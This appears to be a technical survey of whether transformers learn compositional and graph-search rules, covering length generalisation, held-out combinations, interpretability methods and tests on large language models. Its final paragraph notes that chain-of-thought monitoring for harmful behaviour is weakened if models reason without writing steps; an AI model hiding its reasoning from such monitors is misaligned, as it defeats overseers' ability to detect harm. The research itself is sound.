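A model that fails on longer inputs may have learned the rule but have too few layers to apply it enough times. The two-layer connectivity models of Ye and colleagues cannot cover more than nine steps, even if they use the correct algorithm. In LEGO, ALBERT needed at least four layers to find the fourth variable and at least six to find the fifth reliably. A four-layer ALBERT that fails on the fifth variable may therefore have learned the right step but lack the layers to apply it again.

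A transformer can also fail on longer inputs because it wasn't trained on the later positions. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, the vector for position 60 is never trained, and the model may process a token there incorrectly even if it has learned the rule. Untrained positions can't explain why Chen's graph model fails at 10 hops, because that model receives no position information.

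A third cause is *attention dilution*. Suppose a token's score for the one token it needs is 5 higher than its scores for all the others. With T tokens, the softmax gives the right one a weight of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + T − 1).

If the right token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, it receives 60 percent of the attention weight in an input of 100 tokens but only 13 percent in an input of 1,000. To keep the weight at 60 percent, the difference in scores would have to rise to about 7.3. The right token receives more weight than any other token in both cases, but in the longer input the other tokens together receive most of the weight.

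Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, therefore allow a little retraining in their definition of what it means to learn a task at every size. A model first trains on a fixed number of problems of size up to T₀. For each larger size T, it may then train on

C₀ · log(T / T₀)

additional problems, where C₀ is a constant. The model has *captured* the task if, for every small error rate δ, some choice of T₀, C₀ and the initial number of problems makes it correct on more than a share 1 − δ of problems at every size from T₀ upwards.

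Under this definition, each doubling in size allows the same number of extra problems, whether from 100 to 200 tokens or from 200 to 400. Ten doublings multiply the size by about a thousand but allow only ten times as many extra problems as one doubling. This should be enough to correct for diluted attention but not to relearn the task at each size.

Davidovich and Ringel tested six tasks, over size ranges of up to about 300-fold:

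| Task | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|
| Find an earlier copy of a token and output what followed it | Yes |
| Sort tokens | Yes |
| Find a string of three tokens | On average, but individual runs varied |
| Find the shortest path between two nodes | No |
| Find the maximum flow through a network | No |
| Parse a context-free grammar, in which phrases nest inside phrases | No |

On shortest paths and maximum flow, the number of extra problems needed grew faster and faster, even in networks with 40 layers. The paper's theory doesn't explain this. It proves that infinitely wide transformers can't capture tasks that require more than roughly T³ steps on typical inputs, or T² under a further assumption. Parsing exceeds the T² limit, but shortest paths and maximum flow fall within it.

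Whether a model meets the definition also depends on how the experimenter generates large problems. In relation composition with 100 elements and a fixed density of 0.325, a pair has no middle element only about once in 70,000 cases, and this becomes rarer as the tables grow. A model that always answers yes would therefore meet the definition without learning anything about composition. Davidovich and Ringel reduce this risk on graph tasks by choosing densities near the point where large connected groups first appear. But capture by itself can't rule out a shortcut that becomes more accurate as problems grow.

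Different changes to the test can separate the three harmless causes of failure:

| Possible cause | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Add layers or repeats | ALBERT needs more layers for later variables |
| Unfamiliar positions | Require more steps without lengthening the input | Two chains of fixed length with different starting nodes |
| Diluted attention | Train briefly on a few longer inputs | Sorting |

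BERT's failure on LEGO most likely came from a shortcut tied to the training length. Its 12 layers gave it more than enough depth for six variables. ALBERT succeeded on the same inputs, so unfamiliar positions and a larger number of tokens are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Keeping similar examples from giving the answer away

The main danger in tests of unseen combinations is that a model can answer by analogy with a similar training example. Suppose a model stores family facts in its weights, and Ana and Mia have the same mother. Training includes many questions about "Ana's mother" and "Mia's mother", and matching questions always have the same answer. Training also includes a question about where Ana's mother was born, but not the same question about Mia's mother. The model can answer the missing question by treating Ana and Mia as interchangeable, without working out who the mother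 is.

For a good held-out combination, therefore, similar examples don't reveal the answer, but the training data as a whole still determine it. If the data didn't determine the answer, even a perfect learner could only guess.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) presents a test in which similar examples suggest the wrong answer. The test uses a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and Gray removed one entry from the training labels.

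Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Of the seven visible patterns, four give 0 and three give 1. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must get the hidden entry wrong.

The training data still contain indirect evidence about this entry. The model predicts four successive rows, each from its own previous prediction, and the loss ignores cells where the hidden pattern occurs. A wrong value in one of these cells causes errors in the next row, in cells that the loss does include. Gray checked that two rows always contain enough information to determine the hidden output and that one row never does.

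Two-layer transformers could recover the hidden entry, but not reliably. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs got at least 70 percent of the hidden cells right. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the six patterns that had failed in every run, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

Results for a second rule, with 32 patterns of five cells, show that the information came from predicting additional rows. With eight patterns hidden, models that predicted four rows got 96.7 percent of the hidden cells right. Models that predicted only one row got 63.1 percent, about the same as always giving the most common hidden output. Accuracy also depended on the number of visible patterns, falling from 99.8 percent with 14 hidden to 55.3 percent with 16.

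So the transformers could do more than copy from similar examples. They learned the rule from indirect evidence, since errors in later rows provided feedback when their prediction for the hidden entry was wrong.

### Held-out pairs of operators

Gray's second task is closer to ordinary composition. It has seven operators that act on the binary digits of whole numbers from 0 to 63. Given the input 13, 6, 18, 27 and 5, for example, the model must find the two operators that make (13 ? 6) ? 18 equal to 27. The answer is XOR, which gives a 1 where two digits differ, followed by OR, which gives a 1 where at least one digit is 1. The model must name these operators and apply them with 5 in place of 18, writing 13 XOR 6 = 11 and 11 OR 5 = 15.

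There are 49 ordered pairs of operators. Gray left one out of training and trained on the other 48, with about 3,000 examples each, then repeated this for every pair. The models scored between 88 and 94 percent on the pairs they had seen. These are the results for four held-out pairs, averaged over three runs:

| Held-out pair | With written steps | Operator names only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 29.1% |
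| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 14.5% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% |

With written steps, the average score across all 49 pairs was 41.8 percent, with a range of 9.2 to 73.2 percent. The best of Gray's similarity-based methods scored no higher than 18.2 percent on any pair. Renaming the operators with arbitrary letters made little difference. The models had therefore learned something they could recombine, but they did so much less reliably than their scores on familiar pairs suggest.

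Gray attributes the low score for right shift to lost information. A right shift drops the last binary digit, so 12 and 13 both become 6. When different inputs give the same output, the training examples contain less evidence about what the operator does. A model can then learn an approximate version of the operator that works in the familiar pairs but fails in a new one.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. The models did about twice as well on AND followed by left shift, even though this pair destroys more information. AND erases a digit wherever the other number has a 0, and the left shift drops another digit.

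Gray also notes that the hardest of the 49 operator pairs combine closely related operators, such as OR and AND. But OR gives the same output as XOR for three of the four possible pairs of digits and the same output as AND for only two, and XOR followed by OR was the easiest operator pair.

A lack of evidence in the training data can't be the main problem. Gray also wrote a program that estimates a table for each operator from the training examples and then tries every pair of operators. Its accuracy was 99.8 percent on right shift followed by XOR, and at least 99.2 percent on each of the seven pairs for which Gray reports its score. The program has an advantage because Gray built in the assumption that each operator works the same way in every pair. The transformer had to learn this from the data, and apparently did so only in part.

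### Knowing a fact in the wrong layer

Experiments with invented functions suggest one reason a model may fail to recombine what it has learned. Ramesh and colleagues trained transformers to apply five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each function replaced every symbol with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five positions had four possible functions plus the option of doing nothing, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

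When the models wrote out the string after each function, they reached nearly perfect accuracy on all 3,125 combinations after training on 30 to 100 of them, but not after training on single functions alone. When they had to give the final string immediately, they failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000.

Ramesh and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. To apply F and then G in a single pass, a model must compute G in a later layer than F, and the reverse order requires F in the later layer. The model may have to learn each function several times, in different layers, and training may not be enough to make this happen. If the model writes out each step, it can reuse the same layers for every function.

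The layer order isn't always an obstacle. When models also trained on pairs in which one function changed the symbols and the other rearranged them, 250 of the 625 possible pairs were enough for immediate answers on the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this was easier because the two functions affect different properties of the string.

The same difficulty appeared when models had to combine facts stored in their weights. *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds of question. Composition questions, such as where someone's mother was born, join two facts. Comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, compare two facts. In both cases, the model learned all the individual facts, but its training included only some of the questions that combine them.

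The models first fitted the training questions without being able to answer new ones. Much later, after a great deal of further training, they began to answer new ones as well. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Its extent depended on which facts the new questions used:

| Facts in the new question | Composition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in other combined questions | Learned after long training | Learned after long training |
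| Seen only on their own | Not learned | Learned after long training |

Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles that of Ramesh and colleagues. In composition questions, the model needs the second fact only after finding the first, so it must store the second fact in its later layers. If a fact has never been the second step of a training question, training has not pushed the model to store it there. In comparison questions, the model can look up both facts at the same time, in the same layers. Sharing weights between layers lets any layer retrieve any fact, and doing so improved the results on composition, which supports this explanation.

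Later work questions what the successes with composition show. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that a model can answer many new two-step questions by swapping parts that have given identical results in the same contexts, as with Ana and Mia. Facts seen only on their own never share such a context, so swapping can't help with them. The paper also finds that the training data needed for two-step questions grows at least with the square of the number of symbols, and that a model 20 times larger doesn't need less. On this view, grokking may produce a well-organised form of substitution instead of a rule that works for every stored fact. Wang and colleagues' results fit both descriptions, except for the case where composition failed, which fits only substitution.

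Written intermediate steps also help models with unseen combinations. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) trained models on short fragments of longer chains and tested them on whole chains that had never appeared in training. The models could join the fragments when the prompt contained a few worked examples with intermediate steps.

### Problems that require more than one path

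To solve most of these tests, a model has to find one path and process its steps in order. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) argues that this makes them too narrow as tests of relational reasoning. Some recent models have path-following built into their architecture, so they can do well on such tests without being able to handle other kinds of relations. The paper introduces *NoRA*, a benchmark with several levels of difficulty. A model can't solve its problems just by composing the relations along a path.

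Suppose, for example, that two people count as colleagues only if they work for the same company and in the same city. To conclude that Ana and Eva are colleagues, a model has to establish one link through a company and another through a city, then combine them. A model that composes the steps along one path at a time will make mistakes whenever only one of the links exists.

The objection applies to reachability, LEGO, the family-relations task and the two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues. It applies less to SimpleLogic, where a rule can have up to three conditions, each with its own proof, and to nested true-or-false expressions, where each "and" or "or" combines the values of two branches. A model that can follow a single chain of any length could still fail on the last two tasks, because following a chain never requires it to keep one result while working out another.

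## Looking inside the trained model

No finite set of tests can prove that a model has learned a rule, because the model might still fail on a kind of input the tests didn't include. Researchers therefore also examine how a model computes its answers.

Researchers may be able to understand a very simple model from its weights alone. Ye and colleagues, for example, split the weights of their connectivity model into a path-following part and a counting part. For most transformers, researchers study *activations*, the numbers a model computes for a particular input.

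### Reading, removing and swapping activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used probes on a model that finds paths in trees. Each edge in the input takes up two tokens, one per node, so the model has to combine them before it can use the edge. When a probe on the second token predicted which edge the token belonged to, its F1 score was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00, a perfect score, after it. The first layer had copied the first node's name into the second node's token.

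A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, when each token contains a node's whole row of the table, a probe could read off the node's neighbours even if the model only counts them.

*Ablation* removes part of the computation, such as one attention weight, and measures how much the output changes. If the answer becomes wrong, the part mattered somehow. But setting a number to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and that alone may cause errors. A lack of errors is also ambiguous, because another head may supply the same information.

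*Activation patching* uses more realistic values. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers, then copy an activation from the first run into the second. They often measure the effect as

recovery = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second),

where D is the model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. A recovery of 1 means that the copied activation fully restored the first answer, and 0 means that it had no effect. A high value shows that the activation carries the difference between these two inputs. It doesn't show how the model computed that difference, or whether the same activation matters for other inputs.

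### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. Given a binary tree with 16 nodes, it had to write the path from the root to a goal at the end of a branch. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

The model mostly works backwards from the goal. If the path is 7–3–9–4, the second layer finds that 9 lies above 4, the third that 3 lies above 9, and the fourth that 7 lies above 3. The model can then write 3 as the next node after 7. The first of its six layers combines the tokens, and the other five can each climb one edge.

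Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the account is correct. For example, the third layer should output only the node two edges above the goal, so they swapped its output between trees with the same node in that position. Such swaps barely changed the model's performance on paths of up to five steps.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting path segments in tokens that have no further use, such as commas, and joins them to the segment that starts at the goal. Replacing the contents of these tokens had no effect for paths of up to four steps but a large effect for paths of six or more.

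As a fallback, the last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This favors the correct child when the goal is far away and the other child is a dead end, which is common on long paths because a 16-node tree has few nodes left for side branches. When both children lead further, it is only a guess. The model's 99.7 percent accuracy therefore comes from a search with limited depth and a shortcut for goals beyond that depth.

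### Merging paths in general graphs

Working backwards is easy in a tree because each node has only one parent. Saparov and colleagues built a balanced generator to remove such shortcuts, and a node in its graphs can have several parents. Their December 2024 paper compared this generator with their simple random one and with a third that produces path-star graphs of varying shape. For each generator, they trained a six-layer transformer, in which every token could attend to every other token, on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes.

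The model trained on simple random graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, which its training data included. The model trained on path-star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on random ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12, also worked at 13 and 14 but no higher.

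To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

1. Run the model and record its attention weights and the score of its answer.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight of the final token to zero, then to a large value. Mark the weight as important if the answer's score drops clearly.
3. Change the weights in earlier layers in the same way. Mark those that affect the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
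4. For each important weight, replace node names and blank out positions in the input to see which of them cause the two tokens to match.
5. Starting from the first layer, connect each operation to earlier ones that could have supplied the information it needs. Discard those with no route to the output.

The large values in the second step matter because a small attention weight can also carry information. Saparov and colleagues found tokens that attended strongly to every other token except one, and later layers used the exception.

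The reconstructions revealed an algorithm they call *path merging*. Each node's token stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, the token attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. On the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, the sets can grow like this:

| After layer | Set of node 1 | Set of node 3 | Set of node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
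| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

In the fourth layer, the set of reachable nodes stored for node 1 already contains 5, and the set for node 5 contains 9. Merging the two sets connects 1 to 9. If node 1 also had an edge to a dead end, the dead end's set would not contain 9, so the model could pick the correct edge. The distance covered can double with every layer, as with repeated squaring of the table, whereas the tree model mostly climbs one edge per layer.

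The same algorithm works in reverse if each token stores the nodes that can reach it. The model trained on all lookaheads worked this way. In its first four layers, nodes on the path copied mainly from nodes one, one, two and four steps earlier, the same distances as in the table. The model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 seemed to mix both directions. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights.

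They analysed 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path to the final token. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained models. The method did not find path merging in a model with random weights, so it does not find merges everywhere.

However, the method discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. It can show that a complete route of merges exists, but it can't rule out that the answer also depends on something else. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

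### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random seeds per size. The share of runs that learned the task within 236 million examples fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the model larger didn't help. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to find the solution. Architectures closer to those of current language models had the same difficulty with larger graphs.

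Letting the model write out its search made the task easier but did not remove the problem. In *depth-first search*, the model follows one branch until it gets stuck, then returns to a node with an untried edge. A three-layer model learned this for every graph size tested, but larger graphs still took more training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. In a second format, the model alternated between selecting a visited node and naming one of its unvisited neighbours. On large graphs, it selected nodes well but was poor at naming their unvisited neighbours.

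Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, reach a more positive theoretical conclusion. They prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably designed examples and apply it to new graphs. They also prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while it searches, so six layers allow nine steps. This is the same doubling as in path merging, after a few layers of preparation. The learning proof concerns an idealised form of training on those designed examples, so it doesn't contradict the failures on larger graphs.

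The mixture of lookaheads in the training data also seems to have been essential. Frydenlund attributes the success to easy examples that teach parts of the harder ones. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the easier examples by training each model on path-star graphs of a single depth, with only the first step as the label. An eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four, and adding layers or heads didn't help. A fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five steps. Small models can therefore carry out much longer searches than they can learn without easier examples.

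Xu and colleagues also measured how much of the attention to edges fell on the correct path. With three branches, a model that spread its attention evenly would put a third of it there, and a model that had failed to learn the task put 34 percent there. Successful models put clearly more there, and their attention moved from the goal back towards the start. With two branches, however, even successful models put only about half of their attention on the correct path, as an even spread would. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models instead search forwards along one branch and choose the other if they don't find the goal.

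### Whether longer chains use more layers

If a model performs reasoning steps one after another, it should use more of its layers for a longer chain. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with family stories that chain together 2 to 10 relations. The model completes a final sentence with a single word, such as "grandson". To see at which layer the answer emerges, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers.

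Curth and colleagues tested pretrained language models with up to 14 billion parameters. In several of the larger models, correct answers appeared a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, correct answers began to appear at the same layer regardless of chain length. Patching showed that models generally started moving information between tokens earlier when stories were longer. Two previous studies had found no link between difficulty and how models use their layers. Curth and colleagues attribute this to less controlled tasks and to averaging over many tokens.

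The logit lens is also limited because an answer decoded from a model's middle layers may not be the answer the model gives. In one model, up to half of the answers to ten-step stories were correct in the middle layers, but only about 10 percent were correct at the output.

Curth and colleagues also trained two families of models on the task, either by adjusting only the attention matrices or by changing every weight:

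| | Attention matrices only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears later for longer chains | No | Yes |
| More layers move information for longer chains | Yes | Yes, and more overall |
| Accuracy on 11 to 15 relations | Maintained | Lower |

The models that adapted their depth most clearly did worse on longer chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models already use all their layers on chains of the lengths seen in training and have none left for longer ones. But the longer stories are a weak test because they still cover only three generations. They therefore contain more siblings, and adding a sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer. A 15-relation story may need little more composition than a 10-relation one.

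### What each pass of a looped transformer does

Wu and colleagues used graph walks to show that the passes of a looped transformer can perform different steps even though they share the same weights. To find out what determines which step a pass performs, they froze a model trained to walk eight steps in six passes and inserted a small linear map before a seventh pass. The map changes each token separately, so it cannot look up an edge by itself.

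One map was trained to make the extra pass advance one node, and another to make it advance two. On new graphs, the first succeeded in 99.6 percent of cases and the second in 98.2 percent. The same weights can therefore produce an advance of one node or two, depending on the activations that enter them.

Patching showed that attention carries much of this effect. In one experiment, the first run is at node C and moves to D. The second run is at A, and its graph has edges from A to B and from C to E. Copying only the attention pattern from the first run should make the second look up C in its own graph and answer E, which happened in 77.8 percent of cases. Copying the head's whole output should make the second run answer D, which happened in 80.9 percent. Swapping attention patterns between one-step and two-step runs raised the share of two-step answers in the one-step runs from 0.1 to 65.9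 percent.

The maps could have added an ability that the model lacked. Wu and colleagues checked this with five pairs of models that started from the same weights but received different labels:

| Labels during training | One-step map succeeds | Two-step map succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| After every pass | 100% | 13.2% |
| Only at the end | 66.5% | 50.5% |

The same kind of map worked well for one model and poorly for another, so the map seems to select steps the model has already learned. After three uses in a row, however, accuracy fell to 56.3 percent for the one-step map and 23.6 percent for the two-step map.

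The number of passes allowed in training also influences how far each pass advances, according to *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026). A model that processes v positions per pass needs about n/v passes for an input of length n, so at four positions per pass it would need about eight passes for 32 positions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found more regular behaviour. In many looped language models, the activations settle into a cycle, and each layer plays the same role in every pass. These stable roles are compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, since the same lookup can advance a walk by different distances.

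### What an explanation can leave out

An explanation that fits nearly all inputs may still miss the ones that matter. For example, an account of the tree model's usual behaviour may not explain its mistakes on 0.3 percent of trees. Sampling inputs by difficulty helps, because rare long searches then count as much as common short ones. An explanation is more convincing still if it accounts for the model's failures. Saparov and colleagues found that their models often merged smaller sets than they could have, because the training examples never required maximal merges. This explains why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed beyond 14.

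A model can also use several mechanisms at once. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on small graphs that were all parts of one larger graph. The models combined edges from the input but also used edges memorised in training. When the larger graph had 50 nodes, they sometimes wrote paths whose edges existed in that graph but not in the input. Researchers can test whether one mechanism is enough by measuring how much of the model's behaviour it restores. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, copying attention patterns from runs with the one-step map raised accuracy from 39.2 to 61.6 percent, while the map itself achieved 99.7 percent, so attention in those heads was only part of the cause.

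A mechanism found on one input distribution may not operate on another. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on shuffled edges but analysed it only on inputs that listed edges from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary checks suggest that other orders lead to similar mechanisms, with intermediate results stored in different tokens. Saparov and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by analysing both random and balanced graphs.

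Transformers can learn a different algorithm when trained on a different task or input format. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that find shortest paths by comparing distances between edge embeddings. Models in a related study compared node embeddings instead, possibly because their input represented the graph differently.

Without interventions, it is easy to read too much into measurements of a model's internals. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) measured how strongly the attention in each layer varied with the structure of a sequence. On the hardest test, the first layer scored highest in models that read from left to right, and the last layer scored highest in models that read in both directions. Both scores were 0.51, which Liu interprets as the two kinds of model performing equally well in opposite ways. But the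 scores measure attention, not accuracy, and showing whether the models depended on those layers would require removing or patching them.

Failing to find a search inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, either. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares models that answer directly, models that write out their steps and models that do extra computation on internal vectors. Only the last group had activations that matched the intermediate results of a search. The researchers also built pairs of problems that differed in the number of edges leading into a candidate answer. This number strongly affected the models that answered directly but hardly affected those that wrote out their steps, though neither group's activations had shown signs of a search.

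## Applying the results to large language models

Most of the models discussed so far are small transformers trained from scratch on a single task. Whether their limits also apply to large language models depends on what causes each limit.

A limit proved for an architecture holds at every size, but its numerical thresholds change with size. For example, the bit-counting argument against a single layer of standard attention applies only to lists longer than 544 entries when the layer has one head of width 16. With 100 heads of width 128 and 16-bit precision, the threshold rises to about 206,000 entries. A large model also has dozens of such layers, so the theorem hardly restricts it.

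Limits on learning are less likely to apply to large language models. A small transformer has to learn path-finding from labelled examples, while a pretrained model has probably been trained on textbooks and programs that explain it. Pretraining isn't always enough, though. GPT-2 Large failed the path-star task, and the much larger models that Vompa and Tammet tested did poorly on logic puzzles when they had to answer immediately.

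Reinforcement learning also removes one cause of the path-star failure. The Clever Hans cheat depends on teacher forcing, whereas in reinforcement learning the model continues from its own output. If it chooses the wrong first node, it ends at the wrong goal and earns no reward. But the model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, which is why short chains mattered so much in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments.

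Written reasoning and tools change what a task measures. If a model can write out its steps, its number of layers no longer caps the length of the path it can follow. If it can also run programs, it can solve reachability with a few lines of code. A perfect score then shows that the model can choose and apply a suitable algorithm, but not that its layers alone could carry out the search.

### Faith and Fate

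In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested large language models on three tasks with exact answers: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without taking two neighbours.

To measure difficulty, they drew each solution as a *computation graph*, in which every intermediate value is a node with edges from the values used to compute it. For 6 × 34, the first step is 6 × 4 = 24, which gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2. The next is 6 × 3 = 18. Adding the carry gives 20, and joining 20 and 4 gives 204. The depth of the graph is the longest route from an input digit to the answer, which is four steps here.

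GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems like those in training but did far worse on problems that required wider or deeper computations. Training on written steps produced the same pattern. To test for grokking, they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

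They concluded that the models mostly match pieces of a computation to pieces seen in training. Their evidence was that the steps leading to each intermediate value had occurred more often in the training data when the model's final answer was correct.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The formal definition counts matches using the graph that the model produced. A graph containing 6 × 4 = 26 can't match any correct training example at that step, so wrong answers would tend to have fewer matches even if the model didn't rely on matching. Dziri and colleagues also had no access to the models' activations and acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation.

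For products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training data, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products during pretraining. It might also have computed the answer separately from the steps it wrote. In either case, the written steps were not a reliable account of how it got the answer.

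Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the model recovers from an earlier mistake with probability c, the share of correct answers after n steps follows

s_n = (1 − ε) s_{n−1} + c (1 − s_{n−1}),

which approaches c / (c + ε) as n grows. With ε = 1 percent and no recovery, only 37 percent of answers are correct after 100 steps, and the share continues towards zero. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery happens only by luck, so c is tiny. But if a model checks its work and repairs 9 percent of its mistakes at each step, the share never falls below 90 percent. The formula therefore doesn't establish a general limit on long computations.

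The scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. AI systems have since proved major open theorems, including the exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent. Such proofs depend on many steps that nobody had combined before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A failure on a toy task therefore doesn't show that transformers in general can't reason, although it can still reveal a weakness of one model under one kind of training.

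### Problems that combine several paths

*Reasoning models* are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tests such models on relations between regions in space and between intervals in time. Composing two of these relations often leaves several possibilities open, so a model may have to combine evidence from more than one path.

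Suppose county A borders county B, and a forest lies partly in B. The forest could be separate from A, touch it, partly overlap it or contain it. Now suppose a town inside A lies partly in the forest. The town's location alone would allow the forest to partly overlap A or lie entirely within it. Only partial overlap is consistent with both the border and the town, so the forest must partly overlap A.

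The prompt included a table with the result of composing any two relations, so the models didn't have to remember these rules. The best reasoning model tested was OpenAI's o3-mini, which achieved these accuracies:

| Steps per path | Number of paths | Regions | Time intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 68% | 56% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 78% |
| 9 | 2 | 48% | 44% |
| 9 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Random guessing would score 12.5 percent on regions and about 8 percent on intervals. Each measured score comes from only 50 problems, so a score of 48 percent could be off by about 14 points in either direction. The drop from one path to two is much larger than this margin of error.

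The extra steps that come with more paths are unlikely to explain the whole drop. If o3-mini handled each nine-step path about regions correctly 90 percent of the time, it would get two paths right 81 percent of the time and three paths right 73 percent of the time. Its actual scores were far lower. A single path must determine the answer by itself. With several paths, the model may have to track a set of possibilities along each one and then find what the sets have in common. Khalid and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of these comparisons. This supports the criticism behind the NoRA benchmark that single-path tests are too narrow.

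The models differed in a way that was visible in their scores for each relation but not in their averages. On nine-step problems with two paths, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B recognised every case in which two regions were equal, but none in which the first lay strictly inside the second. It had learned to look for a path made up of equalities and at most one other relation, which gives the answer immediately. This rule is always right when such a path exists but doesn't help otherwise. o3-mini got some cases right for nearly every relation but wasn't perfect on any, which suggests that it was applying the table and making mistakes.

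Khalid and colleagues warn that newer models could soon make their conclusions obsolete. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3-mini, so o3-mini's scores are a poor estimate of how they would perform. The test doesn't go out of date as easily, since a program can generate new problems with more paths or longer ones.

### Riddles without a trick

More recent models can still be misled by the form of a question. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the words can be taken in their ordinary sense.

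They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, Gemini 3.1 Pro by the smallest margin. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. When given the first 40 percent of an original riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version.

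Asking how the situation is possible still hints at a trick in the altered questions, but people who read the same wording usually gave the literal answer. A more important limitation is that the models answered without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation. The result shows that large pretrained models can rely on surface patterns when they answer quickly, but it doesn't show whether they would after longer reasoning.

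### Reasoning without written steps

Many experiments on small transformers require the model to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Safety researchers now run similar tests on the largest models because they try to detect harmful behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, which is less useful if the model can do the same reasoning without writing it down.

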